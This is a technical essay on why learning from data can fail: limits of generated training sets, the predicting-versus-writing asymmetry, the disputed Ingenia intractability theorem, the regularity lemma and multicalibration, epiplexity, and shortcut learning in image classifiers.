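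They first drew pairs of queries, $p$ and $q$, with up to ten conditions in $p$ and up to eight in $q$. They tuned the number of variables so that $p$ was contained in $q$ about half the time, and generated both classes by the same process so that a pair's form would not reveal its label. They labelled this seed set with an exact theorem prover. The prover takes exponential time in the worst case, so labelling millions of pairs this way was infeasible.

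Instead, they expanded the seed set a hundredfold by data augmentation, making new examples by altering old ones in ways that preserve the label. For instance, if $p$ is contained in $q$, merging two variables of $p$ makes $p$ more restrictive, so it is still contained in $q$. They made a chain of 99 further pairs from each seed pair, with up to three random alterations at each step.

Five recurrent networks, each trained on 15 million pairs, averaged 94.2% accuracy (standard deviation 0.6 percentage points) on 500,000 new pairs made from a fresh seed set with the same augmentation. Yehuda and colleagues found this suspiciously high for such a simple network and made two more test sets, both labelled by an exact solver. One contained all 537,477,120 pairs with two conditions in each query. Accuracy was lower there, even though always answering "no" would have scored above 90%. The networks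 did worse still on the other set, which contained 250,000 pairs with ten conditions in $p$ and eight in $q$, about evenly split between "yes" and "no".

They conclude that the networks had learned to exploit some property of the generation method. Judging from their list of alterations, this may be its effect on the relative lengths of the two queries, though they did not test this. To preserve a "yes", the program could add conditions to $p$ or delete them from $q$, but could not delete conditions from $p$ or add them to $q$. To preserve a "no", it could add conditions to $q$ but not to $p$. Over 99 steps, $p$ would tend to become longer relative to $q$ in "yes" pairs and shorter in "no" pairs, so a network could score well by comparing their lengths.

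The network probably failed on the small pairs because the training data did not distinguish containment from a rule that takes less computation. Intractability does not explain this failure, since a solver can decide containment by trying to match each condition of $q$ to a condition of $p$, and with two conditions in each there are only four ways to do this. When $p$ has ten conditions and $q$ has eight, there are up to 100 million matchings, so the computation needed for an exact answer may also have contributed. The theorem would also apply to a generator without the drift in length, but a network trained on that generator's output might do much better on both sets.

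A test set from the same generator as the training set has the same gaps, so a high score on it is weak evidence of how well a learner handles inputs that the generator cannot produce.

### How human records escape the theorem

The theorem assumes that every label is correct. Without that requirement, covering every list is easy, because a program can draw any list at random and toss a coin for its label. Human records fall between these two cases. A dispatcher who has to answer "yes" or "no" every morning will answer on the hard lists too, and will sometimes be wrong. Her records can therefore include any list, but nobody can vouch for all the labels. If the company keeps only the labels that someone has verified, it loses hard cases and is left with data similar to the generator's.

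The theorem also assumes that the generator is efficient, which concerns how its running time grows with input size. At a fixed size, an exact solver may be practical, as it was for the 537 million small pairs. A company with no more than 20 stops a day could label all its lists correctly with the Held–Karp algorithm. The theorem does not cover training without labels either. A model that proposes routes and is scored on the kilometres driven can be trained without anyone knowing the shortest route.

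Yehuda and colleagues acknowledge that their result is about obtaining data and does not limit what a network could learn given enough of it. They also point out that many applications require solving only an easier sub-problem. For example, matching images that may be stretched or bent is NP-complete, yet machine learning does very well in computer vision.

Even in NP ∩ coNP, most researchers believe some problems are hard, such as deciding whether a number $N$ has a prime factor smaller than $k$. The full list of prime factors certifies the answer either way, since a computer can quickly check that the factors are prime and multiply to $N$. A generator can pick random primes, multiply them and label the result correctly without factoring anything. The model trained on this data gets only $N$ and $k$ as input, and nobody knows a polynomial-time method for finding the answer from them on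 an ordinary computer.

### Text that is easier to write than to predict

The same thing can happen in ordinary text, because people do not always write things down in the order they worked them out. Someone picks the primes 83 and 97, multiplies them, and writes "8051 = 83 × 97". A language model trains by predicting each piece of text from what comes before it, so after "8051 =" it has to find the factors. If the writer had put the primes first, the model would only have had to multiply.

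Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI risk, argued in his 2023 post *GPTs are Predictors, not Imitators* that predicting text can demand more intelligence than writing it. He supposed that somewhere on the internet there is a list of products, each followed by its two prime factors. The list was easy for people or programs to make, but predicting it perfectly would require factoring large numbers.

Log loss shows how much the order matters. Suppose the writer picks two 500-digit primes at random. With base-2 logarithms, each prime takes about 1,650 bits to specify. If the primes come first, even the best predictor loses about 3,300 bits on them and then nothing on the product. If the product comes first, a predictor with unlimited computing power also loses about 3,300 bits, all on the product. A predictor that cannot factor loses about as much on the product and then up to 1,650 more bits on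 the first prime, after which it can get the other prime by division.

Yudkowsky's other example was a hash, a short string that a program computes by scrambling a text. Computing a hash takes a fraction of a second, but for a good hash function nobody knows a feasible way to recover an arbitrary text from its hash. A page that prints the hash before the text is therefore easy to produce but very hard to predict. The difficulty depends on how many texts are plausible. If the text is a common password, a predictor could hash the few thousand most likely passwords and choose the one that matches.

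He extended the argument to text that involves no cryptography. The results section of a scientific paper reports what happened in an experiment. The scientists only had to observe the outcome, but a model that has read only as far as the methods section has to predict it. Some outcomes may be impossible to predict with any amount of computation, because the earlier text doesn't contain enough information. In the factoring example, by contrast, the product completely determines the primes, so the only obstacle is computation.

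This qualifies what the psychology of heuristics suggested about human data. Even if van Rooij's tractable cognition thesis is right, people computed their recorded answers from what they knew, which may differ from what the model is given. The dispatcher's job sheets could present a milder version of this problem. If she plans the route and then writes its total length at the top of the sheet, a model reading from the top has to do something like all the planning she did that morning before it can predict the first number. This task is tractable, but it may need more computation than the model can do for one answer.

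Yudkowsky's argument is about what the training loss rewards. He expected no language model to factor large numbers, and failing to do so raises a model's average loss only slightly, because text that requires it is rare. The argument shows that the difficulty of writing a text does not limit how hard it is to predict. How far a particular model surpasses the writers' abilities is an empirical question.

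### Functions that are cheap to compute and infeasible to learn

In the factoring example, the target takes a lot of computation. A function can also be quick to compute but too hard to learn from examples alone. Suppose a chip in a payment card encrypts each message with a secret 128-bit key. The chip takes microseconds, and an equivalent program, including the key, fits in a few kilobytes. A million recorded messages and their encrypted versions are almost certainly enough data to identify the key, since only one key is likely to fit them all. But trying every key at a billion a second would take about $10^{22}$ years, and for a good cipher nobody knows a substantially faster way.

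The obstacle here is the computation needed to find the function during training. The three causes of failure from the dispatcher's records don't apply, because the labels are correct, the data are enough to identify the function, and the function takes little computation to evaluate. Learning theorists have known since the 1980s that such functions probably exist, and they study how hard a function is to learn separately from how hard it is to compute.

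### The Ingenia theorem

Van Rooij, Guest and colleagues (2024) make the most ambitious use of this distinction in *Reclaiming AI as a Theoretical Tool for Cognitive Science*, where they claim to prove that nobody can feasibly create human-like AI by training on human data. They imagine an engineer, Dr. Ingenia, working under ideal conditions. She can draw as many samples as she has time for from a distribution $\mathcal{D}$ of situations paired with human behaviours. The data contain no errors, she may use any learning method that exists or ever will, and a program that does what she wants is sure to exist. That program may even be fast, so the result would hold even if all human cognition were tractable.

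Her task, AI-by-Learning, is to find a program $A$ no longer than a given limit $K$ such that

$$\Pr_{s\sim\mathcal{D}_n}\big[A(s)\in B_s\big]\;\ge\;\frac{|B_s|}{|B|}+\epsilon(n).$$

Here $s$ is a situation described in $n$ bits, $B$ is the set of all possible behaviours, and $B_s$ is the set of behaviours a person might show in $s$. The fraction is therefore the success rate of random guessing. The margin $\epsilon(n)$ must be *non-negligible*, meaning that for large $n$ it is at least $1/n^d$ for some constant $d$. Dr. Ingenia's method may usually fail, as long as it succeeds with some non-negligible probability $\delta(n)$.

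This is a very weak requirement. Suppose each situation takes $n = 1{,}000$ bits to describe and allows two behaviours, only one of which is human-like. If $\epsilon$ and $\delta$ both equal $1/n$, only one training run in a thousand needs to produce a program that chooses the human-like behaviour 50.1% of the time.

The proof relies on a decision problem called Perfect-vs-Chance. The input is a way of sampling pairs $(x,y)$, where $y$ is a single bit, together with a size limit $k$ and a promise that one of two cases holds. Either some efficient program of size at most $k$ predicts $y$ from $x$ perfectly, or no program of that size beats chance by more than $1/2^{n^{1-c}}$, for a constant $c$ between 0 and 1. (For $n=1{,}000$ and $c=1/2$, this is about three in ten billion.) The complexity theorist Shuichi Hirahara proved in 2022 that deciding which case holds is intractable under standard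 assumptions, even though the gap between them is nearly as large as possible.

Now suppose that a fast method for AI-by-Learning existed. Anyone could use it to solve Perfect-vs-Chance:

1. Treat each $x$ as a situation and each $y$ as the behaviour, set $K=k$, and run the learning method many times on samples.
2. Test every resulting program on fresh samples and keep the most accurate one.
3. If it is clearly better than chance, answer that a perfect program exists. Otherwise answer that none does.

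If a perfect program exists, each run has a non-negligible chance of producing a program that beats guessing. With the numbers above, 5,000 runs would have a 99.3% chance of producing at least one such program, and testing each program on about 25 million fresh samples would be enough to detect an advantage of 0.1 percentage points. If no program beats chance, the best one will score close to 50%. The numbers of runs and samples grow only polynomially with $n$, so the procedure would be fast, which contradicts Hirahara's result. Therefore, no fast method for AI-by-Learning exists.

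Van Rooij and colleagues conclude from this that any AI system made in the next few decades is at best a "decoy", which looks human-like only until someone tests it rigorously. They say the same of models of single capacities, such as language or perception, because people use those capacities in an unlimited range of situations. They also reject building a mind piece by piece, arguing that a tractable way of making and combining the pieces would be a tractable way of making the whole.

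### Which distribution the proof is about

In *Barriers to Complexity-Theoretic Proofs that "AGI" Using Machine Learning is Impossible* (2024), the computer scientist Michael Guerzhoy argues that the reduction fails if AI-by-Learning is a problem about human behaviour, because $\mathcal{D}$ changes its meaning between the informal problem and the proof. In the informal problem, Dr. Ingenia's method has to work on human behaviour, but the reduction runs it on samples from Perfect-vs-Chance, which can come from any distribution that a polynomial-time program can sample. Nobody has shown that those samples resemble anything people do, so a method could succeed on human behaviour and fail on them. Guerzhoy grants that the proof would work if AI-by-Learning meant learning from any such distribution, but it would then show only that some tractable functions are infeasible to learn, which learning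 theorists already knew.

He also argues that the proof leads to absurd conclusions. The proof doesn't depend on the samples being human behaviour, so one could replace them with the images and labels of ImageNet, a large collection of photographs sorted into categories. It would then show that no feasible method can learn to classify ImageNet, which neural networks have done successfully since 2012. It would even rule out learning to tell whether an image's average brightness is below 128 on a scale from 0 to 255.

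The proof establishes, under its assumptions, that for every fast learning method there is *some* easily sampled distribution on which the method fails. The disputed conclusion about AI requires that every fast method fails on *one particular* distribution, that of human behaviour. Guerzhoy compares inferring the second claim from the first to calling a particular 3-SAT formula hard because 3-SAT is NP-hard, when the formula might have a structure that makes it easy. Human behaviour has a great deal of structure. A record of chess moves, for example, has to follow the rules of chess. A learning method whose inductive bias suits that structure can succeed where a general-purpose method would not.

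The gap is hard to close because worst-case complexity theory has no straightforward way to classify a single, fixed target as unlearnable. If one fast program behaves like a human in situations of every size, as the set-up allows, then there is also a fast "learner" that ignores its data and prints that program. Nobody knows what it should print, but a proof that no fast learner exists would still have to exclude this learner. A valid proof would need a family of ways in which people might have behaved, with the data revealing the actual one, and would have to show that this family is rich enough to hide the answers to hard problems.

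The theorem also rules out too much if one applies it directly to human data. It would exclude programs that beat guessing by a tiny but non-negligible margin, yet language models already predict human text far better than chance, including text thousands of words long. Van Rooij and colleagues' general reply to apparent successes is that such systems are still wrong in exponentially many situations. But a system can be wrong in exponentially many situations and still be highly accurate. If there are $2^{1000}$ possible situations, a system that errs in one in a million of them is wrong in exponentially many.

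*Combining Psychology with Artificial Intelligence*, a later article by van Rooij and Guest, restates the theorem without discussing Guerzhoy's objection. They write that the sun will die before machine learning produces human-level AI. They add in a footnote that AI systems cannot predict human performance "in a domain-general sense" but may do so on well-circumscribed tasks. Classifying ImageNet is arguably such a task, so this restriction would exclude the example. It doesn't repair the proof, because no step in the proof treats general tasks differently from narrow ones.

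Guerzhoy's objection appeared in 2026 in *Computational Brain & Behavior*, the journal that had published the theorem. He returned to the subject that year in a workshop paper, *Taxonomizing Arguments for Language Model Skepticism* (Guerzhoy, 2026), where he sorts arguments against language models by the kind of limit proposed: that human-level language is impossible to compute, requires too much computation, is infeasible to learn from data, is beyond what the networks can represent, or is not a computation at all. He classifies the Ingenia theorem as a claim about learning, and finds that many informal arguments are also about learning, even when they sound like claims about computation or representation.

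The workshop paper also argues that anyone who takes P ≠ NP for granted may be begging the question. If producing creatures with human-level language is intractable assuming P ≠ NP, and evolution produced them anyway, then either P = NP or something exponentially unlikely happened. Guerzhoy's own objection seems to apply to this argument, because evolution had to succeed only once, and a single success is compatible with any worst-case result. Evolution does show that some physical process can produce human cognition, though it took billions of years and did not learn from records of human behaviour.

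One way to repair the proof would be to find hard distributions within human behaviour. People can follow written instructions, so perhaps human data include the inputs and outputs of arbitrary programs, some of which are infeasible to learn. Guerzhoy doubts that this would work. People have little working memory and carry out long procedures on paper. If the data leave out the paper, learning can become impossible merely because information is missing. For example, no model could predict messages enciphered with a secret one-time pad, a random key as long as the message. If the data include the paper, they contain the intermediate steps, which may make the task much easier. People may also be following familiar algorithms, whose code could be in the training data.

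The dispatcher's finished routes also show only the result of a long procedure, so a model would have to infer the steps. If the company had kept her sketches too, with the neighbourhoods circled and the first attempts crossed out, the model could learn each step separately.

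## A cheap function that passes every cheap test

A model with too little computation for the function behind its labels has to substitute one that takes less computation. In 2009, Trevisan, Tulsiani and Vadhan proved in *Regularity, Boosting, and Efficiently Simulating Every High-Entropy Distribution* that there is always such a substitute that no test from a chosen collection can distinguish from the real function. Complexity theorists call this result the regularity lemma.

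Suppose the question is whether a list of addresses $x$ has a route under 80 km. Let $g(x)$ be 1 if it does and 0 if it doesn't. The lemma also allows values in between, which could represent the share of labellers who answer "yes". The substitute, $h(x)$, is a probability that the answer is "yes". A test is a function $f(x)$ with values between $-1$ and $1$. For example, a test might equal 1 on lists with more than forty stops and 0 on all others. A test detects an error if the average of $f(x)(g(x)-h(x))$ is far from zero. In this example, that would mean $h$ is too high or too low, on average, for long lists.

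### The regularity lemma and its proof

Choose any $g$ with values between 0 and 1, any distribution $D$ over a finite set of inputs, any collection $F$ of tests, and any tolerance $\epsilon>0$. The lemma guarantees an $h$ that satisfies

$$\Big|\,\mathbb{E}_{x\sim D}\big[f(x)\,(g(x)-h(x))\big]\Big|\le\epsilon\quad\text{for every } f\in F,$$

and that combines only $O(1/\epsilon^2)$ tests from $F$, meaning at most a constant times $1/\epsilon^2$. The cost of $g$ does not enter into this bound. Computing $g$ may be NP-hard, or $g$ may be a table of random numbers with no short description at all.

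The proof is a procedure for building $h$, of a kind that machine-learning researchers call boosting. Dwork and Tankala (2025), in *Supersimulators*, use a version with these steps:

1. Start with $h(x)=1/2$ for every input.
2. Look for a test in $F$ that detects an error larger than $\epsilon$. If there is none, stop. If the test's average is negative, use $-f$ in place of $f$.
3. Replace $h$ with $h+\epsilon f$. Then clip the result, setting values above 1 to 1 and values below 0 to 0, and go back to step 2.

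If the procedure stops, $h$ passes every test. It has to stop because every round lowers the squared error, $\mathbb{E}[(g-h)^2]$. Before clipping, the new squared error is

$$\mathbb{E}[(g-h-\epsilon f)^2]=\mathbb{E}[(g-h)^2]-2\epsilon\,\mathbb{E}[f(g-h)]+\epsilon^2\,\mathbb{E}[f^2].$$

The middle term subtracts more than $2\epsilon^2$, because the test detected an error larger than $\epsilon$. The last term adds at most $\epsilon^2$, because $f$ lies between $-1$ and 1. The squared error therefore falls by more than $\epsilon^2$. Clipping cannot increase the error, because moving a prediction of, say, 1.1 down to 1 brings it closer to every possible value of $g$.

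At the start, $h$ differs from $g$ by at most 1/2, so the squared error is at most 1/4. Since the error cannot fall below zero, there can be at most $1/(4\epsilon^2)$ rounds. $h$ therefore uses at most 25 tests with a tolerance of 0.1, and at most 2,500 with a tolerance of 0.01.

An $h$ that passes every test may still be wrong about many individual inputs. Trevisan and colleagues explain that no test in $F$ can distinguish the inputs on which $h$ is too high from those on which it is too low. They also show that if $g$ takes only the values 0 and 1 and $h$ has the right average, then the average error of $h$ is at most about twice that of any function in $F$. For example, suppose that 90% of lists have a short route and no test helps identify which ones. Always predicting 0.9 then gives an average error of 0.18, while always predicting 1 gives 0.1.

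### When the distribution changes

The lemma's guarantee is an average over $D$, and a small example shows how much that matters. Let the input be three fair random bits, and let $g$ be their parity, which is 1 if an odd number of the bits are 1 and 0 otherwise. Let $F$ contain three tests, one for each bit, that return 1 if the bit is 1 and $-1$ if it is 0. Knowing one bit doesn't help predict the parity, because the other two still make it odd half the time. Every test therefore gives an average of zero for $h=1/2$, and the procedure stops before its first round. Tests that read two bits wouldn't detect anything either.

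Now suppose that after training the last two bits are always 0, so that the parity equals the first bit. If the first bit is 1, the test returns 1 and $g-h$ is 1/2; if the first bit is 0, they are $-1$ and $-1/2$. Their product is 1/2 in both cases, so the error measured by this single-bit test rises from 0 to 1/2. If the procedure ran again on the new inputs with a tolerance of 0.1, it would use the first-bit test four times. It would then predict 0.9 when the first bit is 1 and 0.1 when it is 0, and the squared error would drop from 0.25 to 0.01.

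All the new inputs are of a familiar kind, since a quarter of the training inputs also ended in two zeros. The function $h$ made the same errors on those training inputs, but opposite errors on other inputs cancelled them out in the averages.

A richer collection of tests would have caught this. Let $w(x)$ be the probability of $x$ under the new distribution $D'$ divided by its probability under $D$. Then

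$$\mathbb{E}_{D'}[f(g-h)]=\mathbb{E}_{D}[w f (g-h)].$$

In the parity example, $w$ is 4 on the two inputs that end in two zeros and 0 on the other six. If $F$ had included $wf/4$, a test that reads the first bit only when the other two are 0, the lemma would have limited the error on the new inputs to $4\epsilon$. That test detects an error of 1/8 in $h=1/2$ under the original distribution, so the procedure would have corrected $h$ at any tolerance below 1/8.

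Statisticians call this kind of protection *universal adaptability*. *Multi-CATE* (2024) describes it as making a predictor whose average estimate has little bias under a broad class of shifts that need not be known in advance. A theorem in *Multicalibration Boosting* (2026) gives this protection when functions derived from the tests can closely approximate the ratio $w$, so someone must have chosen tests that cover the shift. No choice of tests helps with inputs that have zero probability under $D$.

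### Calibrated ignorance and informative heuristics

The function the procedure ends with depends on how much of $g$ the tests can detect. Let $g(x)$ be the first bit that the payment-card chip from the previous section outputs when it encrypts message $x$. If the cipher is good, nobody without the key can predict this bit noticeably better than a coin toss. If all the tests in $F$ come from people without the key, $h=1/2$ passes them. The result is *calibrated ignorance*, a predicted probability that matches how often the bit is 1 but carries no information about any particular message.

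The chip's own function, which is also easy to compute, passes all the same tests with a squared error of 0 instead of 0.25. The lemma guarantees one easily computed function that passes, but others may have a much lower loss. The same is true of parity, which any model that can add three bits could compute exactly.

The tests in $F$ can detect more structure in the delivery question. Suppose that the spanning-tree check from the previous section rules out a route under 80 km for a third of the company's lists, and that a quick method finds one for another third. Of the remaining lists, 40% have a route under 80 km, but no test in $F$ helps identify which ones. A function that outputs 0, 1 and 0.4 on the three groups then passes every test. Its squared error is 0.08, compared with 0.25 for the best constant prediction. The function is an informative heuristic on the first two groups, while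 on the third it is calibrated but cannot distinguish between lists.

Both quick checks are valid in any town, so this function doesn't have to be a shortcut. Only the value 0.4 is specific to the company's records, and it would be 0.5 too low in a town where 90% of the undecided lists had a short route.

But a shortcut could pass the same tests. Suppose that the lists in the records with long spanning trees happen to be exactly the ones with more than forty stops. Then $h$ could count stops instead of measuring trees. The two versions of $h$ agree on every list in $D$, so every test gives both the same result. They would give different results in a denser town, on a list with fifty stops in a few neighbouring streets.

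### Multiaccuracy and multicalibration

Researchers in algorithmic fairness arrived at the lemma's condition independently. They wanted predictions about people to be right on average within each of many overlapping groups, such as women, people over sixty, and women over sixty. They call this requirement *multiaccuracy*. *Complexity-Theoretic Implications of Multicalibration* (Casacuberta, Dwork and Vadhan, 2024) points out that it is exactly the lemma's inequality when each test marks the members of one group.

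A predictor is *calibrated* if its probabilities match the frequencies, so that among all the patients to whom it gives a 70% chance of being ill, 70% are ill. *Multicalibration* requires this within every group as well. For every test $f$ and every value $v$ that $h$ takes (leaving out very rare ones),

$$\Big|\,\mathbb{E}\big[f(x)\,(g(x)-h(x))\,\big|\,h(x)=v\big]\Big|\le\epsilon.$$

Suppose a model predicts illness at two clinics, with equal numbers of patients in each of the four cells below.

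| | Share ill among patients given 30% | Share ill among patients given 70% |
|---|---|---|
| Clinic A | 50% | 50% |
| Clinic B | 10% | 90% |

The average prediction at each clinic is 50%, and half of the patients at each are ill, so the model is multiaccurate. It is also calibrated across the two clinics combined, since 30% of the patients given a 30% prediction are ill, as are 70% of those given a 70% prediction. But it is not multicalibrated, because its predictions are worthless at clinic A. A hospital that used the model only on clinic A's patients would soon notice this. A multicalibrated model would be calibrated at each clinic.

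Multicalibration also shows more clearly what an easily computed function can capture. Casacuberta and colleagues express it as dividing the inputs into $O(1/\epsilon)$ pieces, with an easily computed rule for finding the piece an input belongs to. Within every piece that isn't too small, none of the tests can distinguish $g$ from a coin with a fixed bias for that piece. For parity with single-bit tests, one piece with a fair coin is enough. The delivery lists form three pieces with biases of 0, 1 and 0.4.

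They also prove that every such piece contains a *hardcore set*, on which functions in $F$ predict $g$ barely better than a fair coin. If 40% of the answers in a piece are "yes", the hardcore set makes up at least 80% of that piece. It consists roughly of all the "yes" inputs and an equal number of "no" inputs that the tests can't separate from them. The theorem doesn't assume that $g$ is hard. If $g$ is itself one of the tests, nearly all the answers within each sizeable piece are the same, and the hardcore sets almost vanish.

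### Tests that cost more than the function

The $h$ in the regularity lemma may be larger than any one of the tests, since it can use dozens of them. The size of a function here is the number of logic gates in the smallest circuit that computes it. Trevisan and colleagues show that some extra size is unavoidable if one has to fix the size of $h$ before knowing $g$. For any size $s$, there is a $g$ that needs somewhat more than $s$ gates and has almost no correlation with any function that $s$ gates can compute. Every $h$ of size $s$ then fails the test that uses $g$ itself.

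Dwork and Tankala get around this by letting the size depend on $g$. They run the boosting procedure but allow much larger tests in each round, for example with sizes up to the hundredth power of the current size of $h$. Adding such a test makes $h$ much larger, but the squared error still falls by about the same amount. With a tolerance of 0.1, the procedure stops after at most 33 rounds. (This bound is higher than 25 because they also round the values of $h$.) When it stops, no test within the current size limit, which is far above the size of $h$, detects an error above 0.1. They call such an $h$ a *supersimulator*. For every yes-or-no function of $n$ bits, there is a size $s$, polynomial in $n$, such that some $h$ of size at most $s$ passes all tests of size up to $s^{100}$.

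Tests this large can run $h$ and compare its predictions with the outcomes, so a supersimulator is automatically close to calibrated, and to multicalibrated for simpler tests. An auditor with far more computing power than the model might therefore test it on inputs from $D$ and find nothing wrong. This applies only in principle, because the polynomial that limits $s$ in Dwork and Tankala's example is $n^{10^{300}}$. In a later paper, *Efficient and Private Property Testing via Indistinguishability*, Dwork and Tankala (2026) credit the result to a 2021 theorem about fairness. The theorem had implied the result, but no one had explored what it meant for complexity theory.

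### Whether training produces such a function

The regularity lemma establishes only that $h$ exists. Constructing $h$ by following the proof would require finding a failing test in every round, which may be infeasible. Casacuberta and colleagues note that learning $h$ from labelled examples may be computationally hard even if $g$ is in $F$. In the payment card example, if $F$ contained one test for each possible key, the test with the right key would detect an error of 1/2 in the constant prediction, but finding that test would mean breaking the cipher.

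Ordinary training only reduces a loss and doesn't search for failing tests, but this can be enough. In *Loss Minimization Yields Multicalibration for Large Neural Networks*, Błasiok, Gopalan and colleagues (2023) proved that a network with the lowest squared loss possible for its size is multicalibrated with respect to every test that a network of $k$ nodes can compute, except at a limited number of sizes. Their proof reuses the boosting step. If a test with $k$ nodes detects an error, attaching the test to the network lowers the loss and adds $k+2$ nodes. The lowest achievable loss lies between 0 and 1, so a few more nodes can lower it substantially at only a limited number of sizes. For tests with 100 nodes and a tolerance of about 0.1, there are at most 10,200 exceptional sizes.

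The result requires a model class that can incorporate the tests. Logistic regression can't, and the logistic model with the lowest loss is sometimes not even calibrated. The theorem is also about the lowest possible loss, which gradient descent, the usual training method, may not reach. Błasiok and colleagues leave open whether networks trained by gradient descent are multicalibrated.

Cao and Vempala (2025) prove a similar theorem for language models in *Provable Long-Range Benefits of Next-Token Prediction*. Each of their tests takes some text and the $k$ tokens (words or pieces of words) that follow it, and classifies the continuation as written by a person or by the model. Suppose a test flags the model's continuations more often than the real ones, by a margin $a$. Making the flagged continuations less likely then lowers the model's loss by at least $a^2/4k$ per token, which is 0.00025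 for a margin of 0.1 and ten tokens. A model therefore passes every test of limited size if no slightly larger model could improve on its loss by that much. The proof is for recurrent networks and, like that of Błasiok and colleagues, assumes that training finds the lowest loss.

With long answers, unlike yes-or-no labels, a fast test can check an answer that no fast function can produce. In the factoring example, a test only has to multiply the model's two numbers, but no known fast model would pass if the product is large enough. This is consistent with Cao and Vempala's theorem, which keeps the network's size polynomial in $k$ but allows a running time that grows faster than exponentially with $k$, long enough for exhaustive search. A fast stand-in is therefore guaranteed for a short label, but not for a long answer that is easy to check. If a model trained to imitate the dispatcher's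 complete routes produced longer ones on average, a test could detect this by adding up the legs.

### How much structure a bounded learner can extract

Calibrated ignorance and informative heuristics are the two ends of a scale, and Finzi, Qiu and colleagues (2026), in *From Entropy to Epiplexity*, propose a way to measure where a dataset falls. Consider all programs that can assign a probability to the data $X$ within a time limit $T$. The best program $P^*$ is the one that minimizes

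$$|P|+\mathbb{E}\Big[\log_2\frac{1}{P(X)}\Big],$$

where $|P|$ is the length of the program in bits and the second term is the number of bits needed to encode the data with its help. The length of $P^*$ is the *epiplexity* of the data, the amount of structure that an observer with this time limit can extract. The second term, for the same program, is the *time-bounded entropy*, which is whatever still looks random to that observer.

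Suppose a dataset has a million yes-or-no labels. A 100-bit program that gives both answers a probability of 1/2 needs 1,000,100 bits in total. A 5,000-bit heuristic that leaves half a bit of uncertainty per label needs only 505,000. If no other program does better, the epiplexity is 5,000 bits and the time-bounded entropy is 500,000. With just 8,000 labels, the totals would be 8,100 and 9,000, and the 100-bit program would be best.

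A pseudorandom generator stretches a short random seed into a long string that no fast program can tell from coin tosses. A million bits made from a 128-bit seed have at most 128 bits of ordinary entropy, which does not depend on how much computation an observer can do. Finzi and colleagues prove that for an observer limited to polynomial time, the entropy is close to the full length of the string, so the observer can do little better than give each bit even odds. They also prove that the epiplexity, the amount of structure such an observer can learn from the string, stays close to a small constant.

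Finzi and colleagues also compared three sources of data that are equally simple to describe. In an elementary cellular automaton, each cell in a row is 0 or 1, and at every step a fixed rule sets each cell's new value from its old value and those of its two neighbours. Any such rule fits into eight bits. They trained language models to predict the state of a random row of 64 cells after 48 steps, which an ordinary computer can calculate easily. Under rule 15, which produces periodic patterns, the models soon predicted perfectly and had little to learn. Under rule 30, which produces apparently random patterns, their loss did not improve. Under rule 54, the loss kept falling slowly as they added compute, and the estimated epiplexity was high. The length of the rule and the number of steps were the same in all three cases, so neither determines whether a limited model learns a useful heuristic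 or nothing.

A second experiment with rule 54 compared models that predicted the final row directly with models that wrote out intermediate rows. With little compute, the direct models did better, and their epiplexity at first increased with compute. Finzi and colleagues suggest that these models were learning how recurring patterns move and collide. Above a certain amount of compute, the step-by-step models suddenly did better and the epiplexity dropped, probably because they had learned to apply the rule repeatedly. If so, the heuristic was quicker to run than exact simulation but required a longer description. In Binz and colleagues' experiments on human choice, by contrast, a penalty on the length of the procedure produced simple heuristics.

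Finzi and colleagues argue that the structure a model extracts may help it with new tasks. They trained models on the same chess games in two formats, one with the moves before the final position and one with the position first. A model that sees the position first has to work out which moves could have led to it. This format gave a higher loss and a higher epiplexity. After further training on new tasks, the position-first models did about as well as the others at chess puzzles and much better at judging which side was ahead.

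These estimates of epiplexity are rough. The simplest is the area between a model's loss curve and its final loss, which Finzi and colleagues say is not a rigorous bound. *Compositional Objectives* (2026) adds that the existing estimates do not naturally provide a signal that takes little compute and can be trained on directly. The only proven examples have an epiplexity that grows with the logarithm of the data's length, so theory guarantees very little structure. Finzi and colleagues also stress that high epiplexity doesn't guarantee success on any particular new task, because it counts all structure, relevant or not. A rule that counts delivery stops adds to epiplexity, and so does a rule that measures spanning trees.

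## Shortcuts learned when the intended function is affordable

Counting delivery stops and measuring spanning trees both take little computation, so limited computing power cannot explain why a model would learn one rule over the other. Tasks whose intended function is also easy to compute provide a cleaner test. If models learn shortcuts on those tasks too, intractability is not the only cause.

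In *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks*, Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues (2020) trained a small network to tell pictures of stars from moons. In the training pictures, stars were always in the top right or bottom left corner, and moons in the top left or bottom right. The network did very well on new pictures with the same layout, but no better than random guessing on pictures that broke the pattern, because it had learned to go by location.

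At least three rules fit the training pictures of stars and moons: the object's shape, its location, and the number of white pixels, since the moons were smaller. Most people would go by shape, and a computer needs very little work to tell a star from a moon. Geirhos and colleagues point out that nothing in the training data indicated which rule they intended. A test set from the same distribution cannot reveal which rule the network learned either, because all three rules classify those pictures correctly. Telling the rules apart requires pictures that differ systematically from the training data, such as ones with stars in the top left corner.

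Larger systems have made similar mistakes. One model detected pneumonia in X-rays from several hospitals but did surprisingly badly on scans from new ones. It had learned to recognize the hospital, for instance from a metal token that appeared on the scan, and used that hospital's pneumonia rate to make a reasonable guess. Animals also learn shortcuts. Rats in a maze once relied on the smell of the paint when they seemed to be distinguishing subtle shades of colour, which their eyes can barely do.

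### Texture and shape

Photographs usually contain several cues to what they show. Geirhos, Michaelis and colleagues (2018), in *ImageNet-trained CNNs are biased towards texture*, made images in which two of these cues disagree, such as a cat's outline filled with elephant skin. They showed 1,280 of these images, from 16 categories, to people and to four convolutional networks, which apply the same small filters all over an image. The networks had learned from the ImageNet photographs. Among answers that matched either the shape or the texture, the share that matched the shape was:

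| | Shape answers |
|---|---|
| People | 95.9% |
| AlexNet | 42.9% |
| GoogLeNet | 31.2% |
| ResNet-50 | 22.1% |
| VGG-16 | 17.2% |

Texture is enough to do well on ImageNet. A network limited to patches of 9 by 9 pixels, too small to show a cat's outline, ranked the correct category in its top five, out of 1,000, for 70% of the photographs.

To test whether ResNet-50 could use shape, Geirhos and colleagues repainted every ImageNet photograph in the style of a randomly chosen painting. This kept the outlines but made the textures useless as a cue. A ResNet-50 trained on the repainted photographs gave the shape answer for 81% of the conflicting images. Texture alone no longer worked, since the patch-based network scored only 10% on the repainted photographs. ResNet-50 therefore had enough computation to use shape, but training on the original photographs did little to make it do so.

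A network could use shape without losing accuracy. A ResNet-50 trained on both sets and then fine-tuned on the originals correctly classified 76.7% of ordinary ImageNet photographs, compared with 76.1% for the standard version. It was also better at locating objects within a scene.

Geirhos and colleagues told their participants that the conflicting images have no correct answer, so choosing the elephant differs from what people do but isn't clearly a mistake. Testing each network on the other's photographs gives better evidence of a shortcut. The network trained on ordinary photographs had the right category among its top five guesses for only 16.4% of the repainted ones, while the network trained on repainted photographs scored 82.6% on ordinary ones.

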